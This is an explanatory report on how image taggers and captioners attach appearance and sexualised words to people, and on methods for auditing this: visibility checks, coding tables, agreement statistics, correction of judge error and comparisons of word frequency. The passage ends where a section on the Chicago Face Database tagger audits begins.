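# Sexualised and Appearance-Related Words in Automatically Generated Captions of People

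## How machines caption people, and which words are at issue

An image captioner is a program that takes a picture and returns a sentence about it. An image tagger is simpler and returns a list of labels. When the picture shows a person, either program may return words about that person's body, skin, hair or makeup, including words that nothing in the picture justifies. *Evaluating CLIP* (Agarwal, Krueger and colleagues, 2021) tested an OpenAI system on portraits of members of Congress and found that it attached labels about hair and appearance to women more often than to men.

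The problem is easiest to see in a neutral headshot: a photograph of head and shoulders with a plain background, plain clothing and a neutral expression. Imagine a woman of about forty in a grey crew-neck sweater, with brown hair, some lipstick, and a bright patch on her forehead where the lamp hit it. A machine could return any of these five captions, all of them invented:

- A person in a grey sweater against a white wall.
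- A woman with brown hair, wearing lipstick.
- A busty woman in a tight grey sweater.
- An attractive woman in a grey sweater.
- A middle-aged woman with oily skin.

A descriptor is a word or phrase that attributes a property to the person in the picture. Appearance descriptors, such as "brown hair", "lipstick", "attractive" and "oily skin", describe the body, face, skin, hair or cosmetics. Some are neutral, while others, such as "attractive" and "oily skin", are evaluative. Sexualised descriptors are a narrower class. They present the person as an object of sexual interest or single out a sexualised body part, as "busty" does. "Grey sweater" is neither, since it describes clothes. "Tight" also describes clothes, but few readers would take it as only that when it appears next to "busty". "Woman" describes perceived gender, which annotators or a program assign from looks and which may differ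 from the person's own gender.

### From picture to words

A tagger uses a fixed set of labels chosen by its developers, who train a network to give each label a confidence score for any picture. The program returns the labels that score above a threshold. For the headshot above, the scores might be woman 0.98, sweater 0.91, lipstick 0.64, beauty 0.57 and chest 0.22 (these numbers are also invented). With a threshold of 0.5, the program would return the first four labels, and raising it to 0.7 would leave only "woman" and "sweater". Google, Amazon and Microsoft all offer taggers, which University College Dublin says can label the objects, occupations, activities and emotions in a large set of images within minutes.

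A tagger can only produce words in its vocabulary, so if the developers left out "busty", no photograph will produce it. This makes a tagger fairly easy to inspect. But a tagger does little to separate what is worth mentioning from what is merely there. *Measuring Representational Harms in Image Captioning* (Wang, Barocas and colleagues, 2022) notes that Google's tool is presented as giving each label separate relevance and confidence values, but the two are the same number.

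CLIP, the OpenAI system in the Congress test, has no fixed vocabulary. It consists of two networks, one that turns an image into a vector (a list of numbers) and one that does the same for a text. OpenAI trained them together on pairs of images and texts from the web, so that the vectors of a true pair end up close to each other. Closeness is measured by cosine similarity, which is calculated by scaling both vectors to length one, multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the products. The result is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The user supplies the candidate texts, CLIP scores each one against the image, and a last step usually converts the scores into percentages that add up to 100 across the candidates.

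Because of that last step, one text always ranks highest, even if all of them fit badly, and each text's percentage depends on the other texts offered. Agarwal and colleagues showed this effect when they had CLIP sort 10,000 face photographs into categories of race and gender, to which they had added terms for criminals and animals. CLIP put 35% of the children aged three to nine in a criminal or animal category. When the researchers added one more category, "child", the figure fell to 4.3%. For people in their twenties, it fell only from 16.3% to 15.0%. Similarly, a user who offers CLIP only "an attractive woman" and "an unattractive woman" for the headshot will get one of the two back.

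The labels CLIP assigns also depend on the probability cut-off. When Agarwal and colleagues gave CLIP 300 occupations for the Congress portraits and kept only labels with a probability above 4%, the most probable labels for both men and women included "lawmaker" and "legislator". With a cut-off of 0.5%, "nanny" and "housekeeper" began to appear for the women, and "prisoner" and "mobster" for the men.

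A captioner writes free text with an open vocabulary, so nobody can read through a list of its possible outputs beforehand. Wang and colleagues describe VinVL, a leading system at the time of their study. A vision model turns the picture into numerical features and a set of labels, and a language model uses these to produce the caption one word at a time. Each word depends on the picture and all the words before it, so the probability of a caption is the product of the terms P(next word | image, words so far). Today's vision-language models work in broadly the same way, but they use a much larger language model and can also answer questions about pictures. A captioner can mention only a few of the things in a picture in one sentence, and it has to attach each adjective to a particular person or thing.

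A captioning model chooses each word based on the preceding words as well as the image, so it can write what is common in text even when the picture shows something else. *When Words Speak Louder than Images* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a beach where women play soccer and men play volleyball. A model asked to complete "Some women are playing __ on the beach" may answer "volleyball". The researchers measure the influence of the text by giving the model the sentence without the picture and computing P(guess) / (P(guess) + P(right word)). If the model then gives "volleyball" a probability of 0.6 and "soccer" 0.1, the score is about 0.86. Across 2,839 items, higher scores were associated with more wrong completions in all five models tested.

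Failure to detect the right object explains only a little of this. Fang and colleagues looked at items where a model guessed wrong from the text alone and did not correct its guess when given the picture. On these items one small model, Gemma 3 4B, still passed 92.9% of checks such as "Is soccer being played in the image?", but only 16.1% of checks that required it to reject a false statement, such as that the women were playing volleyball. On items where it did correct its guess, it passed 59.8% of the checks that required it to reject a false statement.

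The study concerns word completion in general, so applying it to body words is an inference, though a natural one. Wang and colleagues likewise suggest that a language model that has started a caption with "A woman" may go on to reproduce a stereotype. *Women also Snowboard* (2018) reports a related effect, that captioners tend to exaggerate the patterns in their training data. A word that occurs in 60% of training sentences might appear in 70% of the output, because a program that always picks the most likely next word will choose a slightly more common word nearly every time. The same tendency can also remove words. VinVL's captions contained fewer demeaning words than the human captions for the same pictures, and Wang and colleagues think this is probably because VinVL's wording was less varied.

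### Three faults

The invented captions go wrong in different ways, and an auditor needs different evidence for each.

A head-and-shoulders crop of a woman in a crew-neck sweater does not show the size of her chest, so if the caption calls her "busty", the word must come from somewhere other than the pixels. An auditor can establish this fault from one image and its caption, without a comparison group. The only test needed is a visibility check, in which a person judges whether the property is visible in the image.

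Replacing that person with a program is hard, as Wang and colleagues found when they compared 17,360 VinVL captions with human labels for the same photographs. They flagged 65% of the captions for at least one unsupported word, whether or not it described a person. Of the flagged cases, 68% involved things a photograph could show but that were missing from the labels, 23% involved concepts that no photograph can show, and 9% involved words more specific than the labels allowed. The researchers call the total an upper bound, which is reasonable because their method can flag correct words. Their dictionary treats "street" as a more specific term than "road", so a correct "street" could count as an error. A correct "collar" would also be flagged if the human labeller did not list one.

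When lipstick is visible, a caption that mentions it is true. The system is at fault only if it mentions visible makeup for women but omits it for men, and no single caption can reveal that. An auditor has to compare mention rates, the share of captions for each group that contain a given kind of descriptor, among people on whom the feature is visible. Suppose 80 of 100 women and 10 of 100 men wear visible makeup, and the captions mention it for 32 of the women and one of the men. The raw rates are 32% and 1%, but among those with visible makeup they are 40% and 10%. The system still treats the groups unequally, but the ratio between their rates falls from 32 to 1 to 4 to 1 once the comparison accounts for who was wearing makeup.

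Wang and colleagues made a comparison of this kind for objects. Using photographs in which annotators had recorded an object, they controlled for the size and position of objects and tested whether perceived gender still predicted whether the caption mentioned it. It did for 23 of the 500 most common object types. Captions left out a visible tie more often when annotators had labelled the wearer female, and a visible dress more often when they had labelled the main person male. Some of the missing dresses belonged to people in the background behind a man, and leaving those out seems reasonable. Differences can therefore have an innocent explanation even in a careful comparison.

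"Oily skin" is a judgement about something visible. The photograph shows a bright patch on a forehead, which could come from a lamp, sweat or moisturiser as well as oil. "Attractive" is further removed from the image, because no particular part of the picture corresponds to it. Wang and colleagues put attractiveness among the properties that a photograph cannot show. The image generator Midjourney used the word when the staff of Tom's Guide tried it out, describing one editor's selfie as that of "an attractive young woman with long blonde hair". It also described her as posting the picture on Snapchat in 2018, which puzzled her.

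A visibility check can mislead if it has annotators judge whether a word such as "attractive" fits the picture. *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI* (2024) compared CLIP models with human impressions of faces. Only the models trained on the largest dataset reproduced human impressions of traits a face cannot show, such as trustworthiness and sexuality. The more widely a society shared a bias, the more strongly it appeared in the models. An annotator from the same society may therefore look at the headshot, read "attractive", and agree because they share the model's impression, which does not establish that anything in the picture supports the word. It is safer to ask annotators what they can see (shine, lipstick, a scar) and to code the word's positive or negative judgement separately, much as the word lists in *Erasing 'Ugly' from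 the Internet* (2025) mark adjectives as positive, negative or neutral.

### Appearance and objectification

The usual psychological definition of sexual objectification comes from Fredrickson and Roberts's 1997 objectification theory. Chevallereau, Stinglhamber and colleagues (2021) quote it in *My Physical Appearance at the Center of Others' Concerns* as the experience of being treated as "a body (or collection of body parts)" whose value lies mainly in its use to others. *The Relationship Between Social Power and Sexual Objectification* uses the term more narrowly, only for a focus on appearance directed at a woman's sexual body or body parts.

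Philosophers have taken the idea apart more finely. Nussbaum (1995), in *Objectification*, lists seven ways of treating a person as a thing: as a tool, as lacking autonomy, as inert, as interchangeable with others, as something one may break into, as property, and as something whose feelings do not count. None of the seven implies any other, and she leaves open how many must be present before the word applies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Objectification* adds three from Rae Langton, two of which come closest to the trouble with captions: reduction to body and reduction to appearance. (The other is silencing.)

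On any of these accounts, an appearance word is not sexualising by itself. "Freckles" or "short grey hair" helps a reader picture someone or tell two people apart, and neither phrase implies that the person is valued for sexual use. "Busty" does single out a sexualised body part. "Attractive" is harder to classify because it rates looks, but people also say it of colleagues and grandparents, so coders must decide how to treat it. The research literature does not settle the question. Ward, Daniels and colleagues report in *The sources and consequences of sexual objectification* that psychologists have no shared account of how objectification differs from sexualisation, and that different studies use different terms for the same kind of picture, such as a woman in a bikini.

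Context can also sexualise a person without any appearance word in the caption. One of Nussbaum's examples comes from *Playboy*, which printed three photographs of an actress playing tennis with her underpants showing, over the caption "Why We Love Tennis". Searching for a list of descriptors would not flag that caption. Auditors have good reason to use a neutral headshot because it removes most of that context, so if a sexual meaning appears, the caption's wording probably introduced it.

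Words that are harmless individually can have a harmful effect together. Chevallereau and colleagues showed 140 women the questions that a fictitious dating-site user called Antoine wanted to ask them. Half the women saw seven questions of which four concerned looks, including one about using makeup to be feminine. For the other half, only one of the seven did. The women in the appearance-heavy group felt more strongly that Antoine saw them as less than human, with a mean of 3.25 against 1.85 on a seven-point scale. Antoine's introduction also differed between the groups, and the study did not test captions. Still, the result suggests checking how much of a description is about looks, as well as whether any single word offends.

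Plain appearance words also carry gender associations. In *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions*, Wan, Lin and Kreiss (2026) collected ratings from 304 people in the United States on 316 physical descriptions. The raters associated 53% of the descriptions significantly more with one gender than with the others. A caption that omits the word "woman" but keeps the description of her face may therefore still suggest a gender to the reader.

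### Where the captions go

The use researchers mention most often for automatic captions is alt text, the text attached to a web image for people who cannot see it. A caption that describes something outside the frame is especially bad for blind readers, because they will find nothing else on the page to correct a word like "busty".

A photo search engine may index machine-generated captions, or it may compare the query directly with each image, as CLIP does. Konavoor, Dandekar and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Language Models display a strong gender bias*, study models of the second type, which place faces and phrases in a shared space. A skewed association in such a model affects which photographs a search returns, without having to appear as a written word.

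Content moderation systems often output a score for how sexual a picture is. An investigation on the Pulitzer Center's site found that commercial systems rated photographs of women as more "racy" than comparable photographs of men, and linked such ratings to platforms cutting the reach of women's pictures. The testers also tried US National Cancer Institute images of a clinical breast examination. Microsoft's system classed one as sexually explicit with 82% confidence, and Amazon's classed it as explicit nudity.

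Captions also serve as training data for image generators. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) states that the company trained the generator on images and their captions, from public and licensed sources. If a developer trains a generator on machine-written captions that use "attractive" mostly for women, the generator can learn that association even if no one reads the captions.

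## Finding, sorting and counting the descriptors

### Photographs, prompts and repeated captions

An audit of captions starts with the choice of photographs, because any difference between the women's pictures and the men's can affect the captions. If the women's pictures come from fashion sites and the men's from company directories, differences in the captions may reflect clothes, poses and lighting rather than gender. Standard headshots, such as those in the Chicago Face Database, hold most of these constant. Counterfactual images control for more, because they change one property of a person and keep the rest the same.

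Makeup is harder to balance between women and men. *Implicit Diversity in Image Summarization* (2019) reports that in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, 99% of the pictures labelled "Wearing Lipstick" are also labelled "Female". For "Heavy Makeup", the share rounds to 100%. An auditor who draws at random from such a collection will get almost no men in makeup to compare with the women, and has to search for them separately.

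The auditor also has to divide people into groups. Wang and colleagues used outside annotators who could choose only "male" or "female", and they warn that this may have mislabelled or erased some people. A person's own statement is the better record of gender, but perceived gender is still worth recording because a captioner works only from the person's appearance.

The prompt also affects the count, since "Describe this person's appearance" asks for the very words the audit is counting and "Describe this photograph" does not. Limits on length matter too. *Inclusive content reduces racial and gender biases* (2024) asked GPT-4 with Vision, an OpenAI model, about the gender and posture of each person in an image and allowed at most seven words per answer. That limit suited the study's purpose, but it leaves little room for mentions of skin or lipstick.

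They also set the model's temperature, which controls how often it picks a less likely word, to 0.5, reasoning that temperature makes little difference to how well language models solve problems. This is a weak reason in an audit of descriptors, because a model at temperature zero always picks the most likely next word. An adjective with a 3% chance would never appear at that setting, but at temperature one it would appear about three times in a hundred. If the audit concerns a product, it makes sense to use the same temperature that the product's users get.

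Longer captions have room for more descriptors of every kind. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) compared machine-written captions of web images with the original alt text, using VADER, a program that scores how positive a text sounds. The machine-written captions scored significantly higher, which the researchers attributed to their length. A captioner that writes 60 words about each woman and 40 about each man will probably mention more of the women's features, including makeup, so the auditor should also record caption length.

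Since most captioners pick words partly at random, one caption per photograph may miss a rare descriptor, and auditors often collect several. Five captions of one face are not as informative as captions of five faces, however. A standard approximation for the number of independent captions they are worth is

n × k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

where n is the number of photographs, k the number of captions for each, and ρ the correlation between captions of the same photograph. With 300 photographs, five captions each and a correlation of 0.8, the 1,500 captions are worth about 357. The simplest remedy is to calculate, for each photograph, the share of its captions that contain the descriptor, and then to treat the photograph as the unit.

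### From captions to descriptors

Searching the captions for a list of words will find descriptors, but it will also return the same words used in other ways. A search for "chest" will return "arms crossed over her chest", which describes a posture, and "a chest of drawers". "Hot" may describe a woman or her coffee, and "fair" may describe skin or hair, or refer to a carnival.

Wang and colleagues searched VinVL's captions for demeaning words. Because many words have several meanings, they used WordNet, a database that sorts English words by meaning, to produce three counts. The lowest count included only words whose every meaning was on the demeaning list, the highest included words with at least one such meaning, and the best estimate used each word's most common meaning. In 14,560 captions of web images, the best estimate was 28 captions, with a low of 7 and a high of 613. Even the best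 estimate is rough, because a word's most common meaning is often not the one intended in the caption. For example, WordNet gives "accountant" as the main meaning of "controller", but in captions the word usually refers to a video game controller.

Analysing a caption's grammar helps more than using a better dictionary. The same researchers ran each caption through a parser, a program that works out which words belong together, and broke it into objects, objects with their attributes, and relations between objects. Applied to "a busty woman with her arms crossed over her chest", this should give the pair (woman, busty) and the relation (arms, crossed over, chest). An auditor can then keep the pair and drop the relation. A rule that accepts only adjectives attached to the person is too narrow, because it would miss "a woman with a large chest", where the adjective belongs to "chest". Phrases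 such as "no visible makeup" need their own rule. They mention makeup without attributing any, but if a captioner writes them mostly about women, it still focuses on women's makeup.

"Girl" is right for a child but can demean an adult, so a word list alone can't identify when it is demeaning. Wang and colleagues compared captions with human labels to find this and three other known cases, such as animal words for Black people. They searched COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with five human captions each, and found 178 human captions with at least one of the four. VinVL's captions for the same pictures included 27. Women described as girls were the most common case.

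A list also misses every word its makers did not think of. Clustering, in which a program groups similar descriptions, can find some of these words. *How LLMs See People* (Roxo, Marcos and Gonçalves, 2025) used word counts and clustering on two models' descriptions of CelebA faces and found recurring topics that included facial features, hair, clothing and body structure. In *Inclusive content reduces racial and gender biases*, a program formed 20 clusters, and GPT-4 gave each a name of one or two words based on 30 randomly chosen descriptions from it. The names included "sensual", "nurturing" and "dominant".

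Clusters like these are useful for discovering vocabulary but are a poor basis for counting it. The researchers chose 20 clusters, and a different number could split the "sensual" cluster or merge it with another. Reading a few hundred captions without a word list is slow, but it is probably the best way to avoid missing a word.

### Published schemes

Wang and colleagues sort captions by five kinds of harm they do to social groups. A system denies people the opportunity to identify themselves when it imposes a category such as "woman" on them. It reifies a group when it presents a link between looks and group membership as natural, such as that between long hair and womanhood. It stereotypes a group when it repeats oversimplified beliefs that keep the group subordinate. It erases people when it fails to recognise them or the things that matter to them, and it demeans a group when it presents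 the group as less worthy of respect.

Katzman, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms*, apply nearly the same scheme to image taggers. They keep four of the harms and treat the denial of self-identification separately, as a harm to an individual that can lead to any of the others. They note that a tagger which gives men tags about professions and women tags about looks does harm even if every tag is correct, because it suggests that looks are what counts about women. They also note that the tag "beautiful" can demean the groups that receive it less often. A system may therefore do harm with the same word in two ways, by calling women beautiful more often than men and by calling white women beautiful more often than Black women. An auditor who compares only women with men would miss the second pattern.

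The researchers also group the ways of measuring such harms into five approaches:

- Incidence: does the system ever call a person in a headshot "busty"?
- Distribution: does it use appearance words more for women than for men?
- Performance: is it equally accurate about both?
- Perturbation: does the caption change if the auditor alters the picture?
- Internals: what has the model learned to associate with gender, and which parts of the picture does it rely on?

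Katzman and colleagues show that each approach can be used for each of the four harms. Readers therefore cannot tell from a table of counts which harm the auditor had in mind, so the auditor has to state it in the report.

Captions are hard to code by harm, because a single caption seldom reveals a stereotype. It is easier to code what each word is about, and van Miltenburg, Elliott and Vossen (2018) offer a taxonomy for this in *Talking about other people*. The three researchers started with 5,526 phrases that people had used for the men, women and children in Flickr30K, a collection of captioned photographs. Each phrase ended in a word like "girl" or "man". After cleaning, 3,401 different phrases remained. The researchers sorted these by hand and added a category whenever several phrases didn't fit the existing ones. They ended with 20 categories and 341 phrases that they could not fully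 place.

Their categories include attractiveness, build, weight, cleanliness and amount of clothing. Some are too broad for this report. Build includes both "heavy chested" and "muscular", and attractiveness includes both "sexy" and "cute", so a count of either category would mix sexualised descriptors with ordinary ones. No category covers cosmetics or skin. The researchers doubt that another team would arrive at the same categories, and all their material is in English.

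The word lists in *Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet* cover skin in detail. The researchers took parts of the face and ways of describing skin from dermatology, then asked GPT-4 for positive, negative and neutral adjectives for each. The negative skin words include "oily", "greasy", "blotchy" and "acne-prone". The positive ones include "dewy" and "glowing", and the neutral ones "freckled" and "olive". A shiny forehead could plausibly be called either "dewy" or "greasy".

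GPT-4's judgements of tone are sometimes inconsistent. "Pale" skin appears as both negative and neutral. "Stocky" and "curvy" are both neutral in the list for general appearance, but in the list for body type "stocky" is negative and "curvy" is positive. The lists have no category for the chest or makeup, perhaps because the researchers made them to prompt image generators, so anyone coding captions will have to add both.

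### A coding table

The table below combines these schemes. It uses categories from van Miltenburg and colleagues and skin words from the beauty lists, and it lists the sexualised body parts separately. Its rulings on borderline cases are proposals. Others would be defensible, provided the auditor decides on them before seeing the results.

| Code | Count | Do not count | Borderline case |
|---|---|---|---|
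| Body part | "busty", "heavy chested", "large chest" | "arms crossed over her chest" | "Broad-chested", said of a man: count it |
| Body size | "slim", "overweight", "heavyset" | "tall" | "Curvy": count here, and also under sexual content if the rest of the caption is sexual |
| Cosmetics | "lipstick", "eyeliner", "heavy makeup" | "painted sign" | "No visible makeup": record separately |
| Skin condition | "oily", "freckles", "acne", "dewy" | "olive", "dark" (skin colour) | "Rosy cheeks": count here unless the caption names blusher |
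| Attractiveness | "attractive", "pretty", "handsome" | "friendly", "tidy" | "Beautiful smile": count it, and note that it rates one feature |
| Sexual content | "sexy", "seductive" | "sleeveless" | "Tight sweater": clothing alone, but count it if the caption also has a body-part code |

Coders can give one phrase several codes, and they also mark its tone as positive, negative or neutral. The body part and sexual content codes make up the sexualised descriptors. The other four codes are appearance descriptors, which an auditor should report separately.

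The decision on "broad-chested" can bias the comparison between women and men. A table that counts "busty" but omits words for men's chests could show a gap even if the captions mentioned women's and men's chests equally often. The two words differ in sexual meaning, so it is worth reporting the result with and without the men's words.

### Applying the codes

Word lists are cheap, and anyone can rerun them, which makes them a good first pass. The decisions about context still need a reader.

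Human coders should work independently on the same sample. Replacing "woman", "man", "her" and "his" with neutral words beforehand helps, since a coder may read "tight sweater" differently after "woman". This hides the person's gender only partly, because words like "lipstick" or "beard" will still reveal it.

How far two coders agree is harder to judge than it looks. Most captions contain no sexualised descriptor, so two coders who hardly ever use the code will agree nearly all the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

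κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

p_o is the share of captions on which the coders agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses the code. Suppose two coders read 600 captions and each marks ten as mentioning a sexualised body part. If only two of the captions they mark are the same, they still agree on 584 of the 600, or 97.3%. Chance alone would give 96.7%, so kappa is only 0.19. If eight are the same, they agree on 99.3% and kappa is 0.80. Reporting only the percentages would make the two cases look almost identical.

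A high kappa shows only that coders apply the table consistently. Van Miltenburg and colleagues warn that consistent labels may still be false.

Toxicity filters score how offensive a text is likely to seem, without human coders. *Uncovering Bias in Large Vision-Language Models with Counterfactuals* (2024) used one, the Perspective API, on several models' responses to images of people. One model, InstructBLIP, produced its more toxic and insulting texts mainly for images of obese, old and tattooed men and obese women, so a filter can pick up insults about body size. But "An attractive woman in a grey sweater" is a compliment, and a filter is unlikely to score it as toxic. Low toxicity scores are therefore almost no evidence of whether captions contain attractiveness words.

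Averages can hide rare cases too. In the larger follow-up, *Uncovering Bias in Large Vision-Language Models at Scale with Counterfactuals* (2024), average differences in toxicity between groups were mostly small, but several models reached high scores at the 90th percentile. Both studies also note that safeguards in OpenAI's service may have blocked toxic text. If so, the results reflect the model and its safeguards together. Auditors should record refusals and empty answers as separate outcomes, so that a captioner's refusal to describe some women isn't counted as a non-toxic description.

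A language-model judge is a model that reads each caption and applies the coding table. It can tell a posture from a chest size, which a word list cannot, but it makes mistakes, and with rare descriptors these can swamp the result. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) explains that the raw share of texts a judge flags is generally a biased estimate, and that most evaluations report it without an interval. The remedy is to have people label a sample that the judge also labels. From this sample the auditor estimates the judge's sensitivity, the share of true cases it flags, and its specificity, the share of other cases it leaves alone. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the classic correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

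true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 97%, and flags 5% of women's captions and 3% of men's as sexualised. The formula gives 0.02 / 0.87, or 2.3%, for the women and zero for the men, so every flag on a man's caption could be a false alarm. The women's figure is also uncertain. If the specificity was estimated from 200 harmless captions, six of which the judge wrongly flagged, the true false-alarm rate could be anywhere between about 1.4% and 6.4%, and a rate at the upper end would account for all the flags on women's captions too. The judge may also make more false alarms about women than about men, so the human-labelled sample should be large enough to check each group separately.

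Asking the judge the same question several times helps less than expected, because a judge that misreads "tight" once will probably misread it again. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez (2025) tested a model that assumes repeated answers about one item are independent once its true label is known. The model's 95% intervals for the judge's false acceptance rate missed the value from human labels in all 42 settings. When the researchers allowed the answers to be correlated, the intervals covered the right value about 90% of the time on one balanced dataset.

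With only a few hundred captions, it is easier to check the judge's results by hand. In an audit of 300 women and 300 men, the judge above would flag 24 captions, which a person can read in a few minutes. They can then spend the rest of the hour reading unflagged captions to see what the judge missed.

### Checking what the photograph shows

For the visibility check, annotators look at each photograph and answer whether there is makeup on the person's face and whether they can see the size of the person's chest. They don't see the captions, because a caption that mentions lipstick would suggest the answer. They also need an "unsure" option, since foundation can be impossible to see.

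Annotators have to check every photograph for a feature such as makeup, including photographs whose captions do not mention it. Checking only those with captions that mention makeup would reveal false mentions, but not how many people wore visible makeup that the captioner did not mention. Annotators' expectations may also distort the result. If they overlook light makeup on men, the captioner will seem to mention a larger share of men's makeup than it does.

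*BioPro* (2025) separates images in a similar way for gendered words. It measured the share of captions containing such words in 3,410 COCO images where the person's gender was unclear, for example because the camera was behind them, and in 10,780 where annotators had assigned a gender. The aim was a low share in the first set, where a word like "woman" is a guess, without much change in the second, where it describes the person.

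Researchers need to ask annotators directly about body words, because an automatic check may miss them. Wang and colleagues do not count build or weight among the things no photograph can show, so their comparison with human labels would flag "busty" on a headshot only if those labels did not include the word.

The same comparison can help locate the source of an unsupported word. Wang and colleagues distinguish four stages: human labels, the vision model's labels, human captions and machine captions. If "busty" appears in the machine's caption but not in the vision model's labels, it came from the human captions used for training or from the language model. Many current systems produce no intermediate labels, so an auditor would need a separate vision model to try this.

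### Comparing women and men

The basic measure is the difference between two mention rates. If x_W of n_W women's captions and x_M of n_M men's captions contain a descriptor, then

difference = x_W / n_W − x_M / n_M

With p_W and p_M for the two rates, the standard error is

√( p_W(1 − p_W) / n_W + p_M(1 − p_M) / n_M )

and the difference plus or minus 1.96 standard errors gives an approximate 95% interval. The approximation works badly when a group is tiny or a count is zero. The intervals in the next table therefore use Newcombe's method, which calculates an interval for each group and then combines them.

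The meaning of a rate depends on whether its numerator counts labels or captions. *Facial Analysis Systems and Down Syndrome* (2025) reports that image taggers assigned 316 aesthetic labels to women and 135 to men. One photograph can receive several labels, so these totals do not show how many women and men received at least one. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* counts captions with at least one crime-related word, which gives a true mention rate. That rate was nearly three times as high for men as for women, but the ratio alone does not show that such words were rare for both.

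In an invented audit, an auditor has headshots of 300 women and 300 men, with one caption each. The captions mention makeup for 96 women and 3 men, and annotators see makeup in 150 of the women's photographs and 6 of the men's. Annotators see makeup in every photograph whose caption mentions it. The captions also mention chest size for 9 women and no men, but annotators cannot see it in any photograph.

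| Comparison | Women | Men | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makeup, all photographs | 96 of 300 (32%) | 3 of 300 (1%) | 31 points | 26 to 37 points |
| Makeup, where visible | 96 of 150 (64%) | 3 of 6 (50%) | 14 points | −18 to 46 points |
| Chest size, all photographs (never visible) | 9 of 300 (3%) | 0 of 300 (0%) | 3 points | 1.1 to 5.6 points |

The makeup gap falls from 31 points to 14 when the comparison includes only people with visible makeup. Most of the raw gap arises because women were more likely than men to be wearing it. If the captions had mentioned visible makeup at the same rate for men as for women, they would have mentioned it for about four men instead of three, and the raw gap would still have been almost 31 points.

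With only six men in the comparison, the interval around the remaining 14-point gap runs from a large gap in one direction to a larger one in the other, so the result isn't evidence of equal treatment either. An auditor would need about 190 people with visible makeup in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 14 points. Only 6 of the 300 men in this sample wore visible makeup, so finding 190 at that rate would take photographs of about 9,500 men. Recruiting men who wear makeup would be far more practical. Captions that dwell on women's looks can also stereotype them even if every word is accurate, an objection Katzman and colleagues raise about correct tags. To test for this, the auditor could check whether the captioner mentions men's visible beards at the same rate as women's visible makeup.

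Accounting for visibility does not change the difference in mentions of chest size. Annotators could not see chest size in any of the 600 photographs, so all of them remain in the comparison, with nine mentions among 300 women and none among 300 men. The interval for this three-point difference excludes zero. Fisher's exact test, which is suited to small counts, gives a probability of about 0.004 for a split at least this uneven if gender made no difference. The captioner could still mention chest size for some men, since a true rate of up to about 1% would fit the data. The nine captions would be faults even without the comparison, which adds only that the fault falls on women.

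### Searching the whole vocabulary

A coding table covers only what its author chose to look for. To search every word in the captions for differences between groups, many researchers use a method from Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn (2008), in *Fightin' Words*. They compared how Democrats and Republicans in the US Senate spoke about abortion, and showed why simpler rankings fail. When they subtracted one party's rate for each word from the other's, very common words such as "to" and "the" ranked highest, because small random differences in common words are large in absolute terms. When they used ratios, rare words ranked highest. The odds of a Republican using "April" were 7.4 times those of a Democrat, compared with 5.4 times for forms of "baby". They also did not favour deleting common words beforehand, as many programs do, because that would have removed "her".

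Their solution is to add an imaginary earlier sample of text to both groups' counts, called a Dirichlet prior. For a word w, let y_W and y_M be its counts in women's and men's captions, and n_W and n_M the total numbers of words. Let α_w be the word's count in the imaginary sample and α_0 the size of that sample. The log-odds ratio is then

δ = ln[ (y_W + α_w) / (n_W + α_0 − y_W − α_w) ] − ln[ (y_M + α_w) / (n_M + α_0 − y_M − α_w) ]

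with a variance of about 1 / (y_W + α_w) + 1 / (y_M + α_w). Dividing δ by the square root of the variance gives a z-score, by which the method ranks the words. In the version with an informative prior, each word's share of the imaginary sample matches its share of a larger body of text. A rare word then needs strong evidence to rank highly, and a word that one group never receives no longer gets an infinite score.

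Suppose each caption in the invented audit has 12 words, which gives each group 3,600 words. The nine captions about chest size all use "busty", and "makeup" occurs 96 times in captions of women and three times in captions of men. With an imaginary sample of 1,000 words in the same proportions as all the captions together, "busty" has an α_w of 1.25, a log-odds ratio of 2.11 and a z-score of 2.2. "Makeup" has an α_w of 13.75, a log-odds ratio of 1.90 and a z-score of 7.2.

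The ranking puts "makeup" far above "busty", although the makeup gap mostly reflects who was wearing makeup and "busty" had no basis in any of the pictures. The method compares texts without using the photographs, so its results are candidates for the visibility check.

A z-score above 1.96 or below -1.96 is usually taken to mean that a difference is unlikely to be chance, but among 400 words with no real difference, about 20 would still pass one of those marks. Auditors can guard against this by finding words that appear to differ in the captions of half the photographs, then testing those words on the captions of the other half.

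## Audits of image taggers on standard headshots and official portraits

### The Chicago Face Database

The Chicago Face Database is a free set of headshots that psychologists made for experiments on how people perceive faces. In *The Chicago face database*, Ma, Correll and Wittenbrink (2015) describe photographing the first 158 people in the set, who were aged 18 to 40 and identified as Black or white. Each person wore a grey T-shirt and sat in front of a white cloth, at a fixed distance from an eye-level camera, with three lamps lighting the face and hair. From several shots of each person, the researchers chose one with a neutral expression and a straight head. They then used Photoshop to remove earrings, piercings and facial hair, scale the faces to about the same size, match the colour temperature and add a plain white background.

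The published protocol does not mention makeup, so people presumably kept on any they were already wearing. If a tagger labels the women in these pictures differently from the men, the cause could be lipstick, plucked eyebrows or hair length, but it can't be pose, backdrop or neckline.

The photographs come with human ratings and face measurements. The 1,087 raters each scored 10 or 15 faces for attractiveness, trustworthiness and other traits on a scale from one to seven, and were asked to compare each person with others of the same race and gender. Two research assistants measured features such as nose width, lip thickness and the median brightness of the face. Neither the ratings nor the measurements cover makeup or skin condition, so an auditor who needs to check whether these are visible has to arrange that separately. The database later grew to include Asian and Latino people. The tagger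 audits used 597 faces, 307 of women and 290 of men.

### Six taggers in 2018

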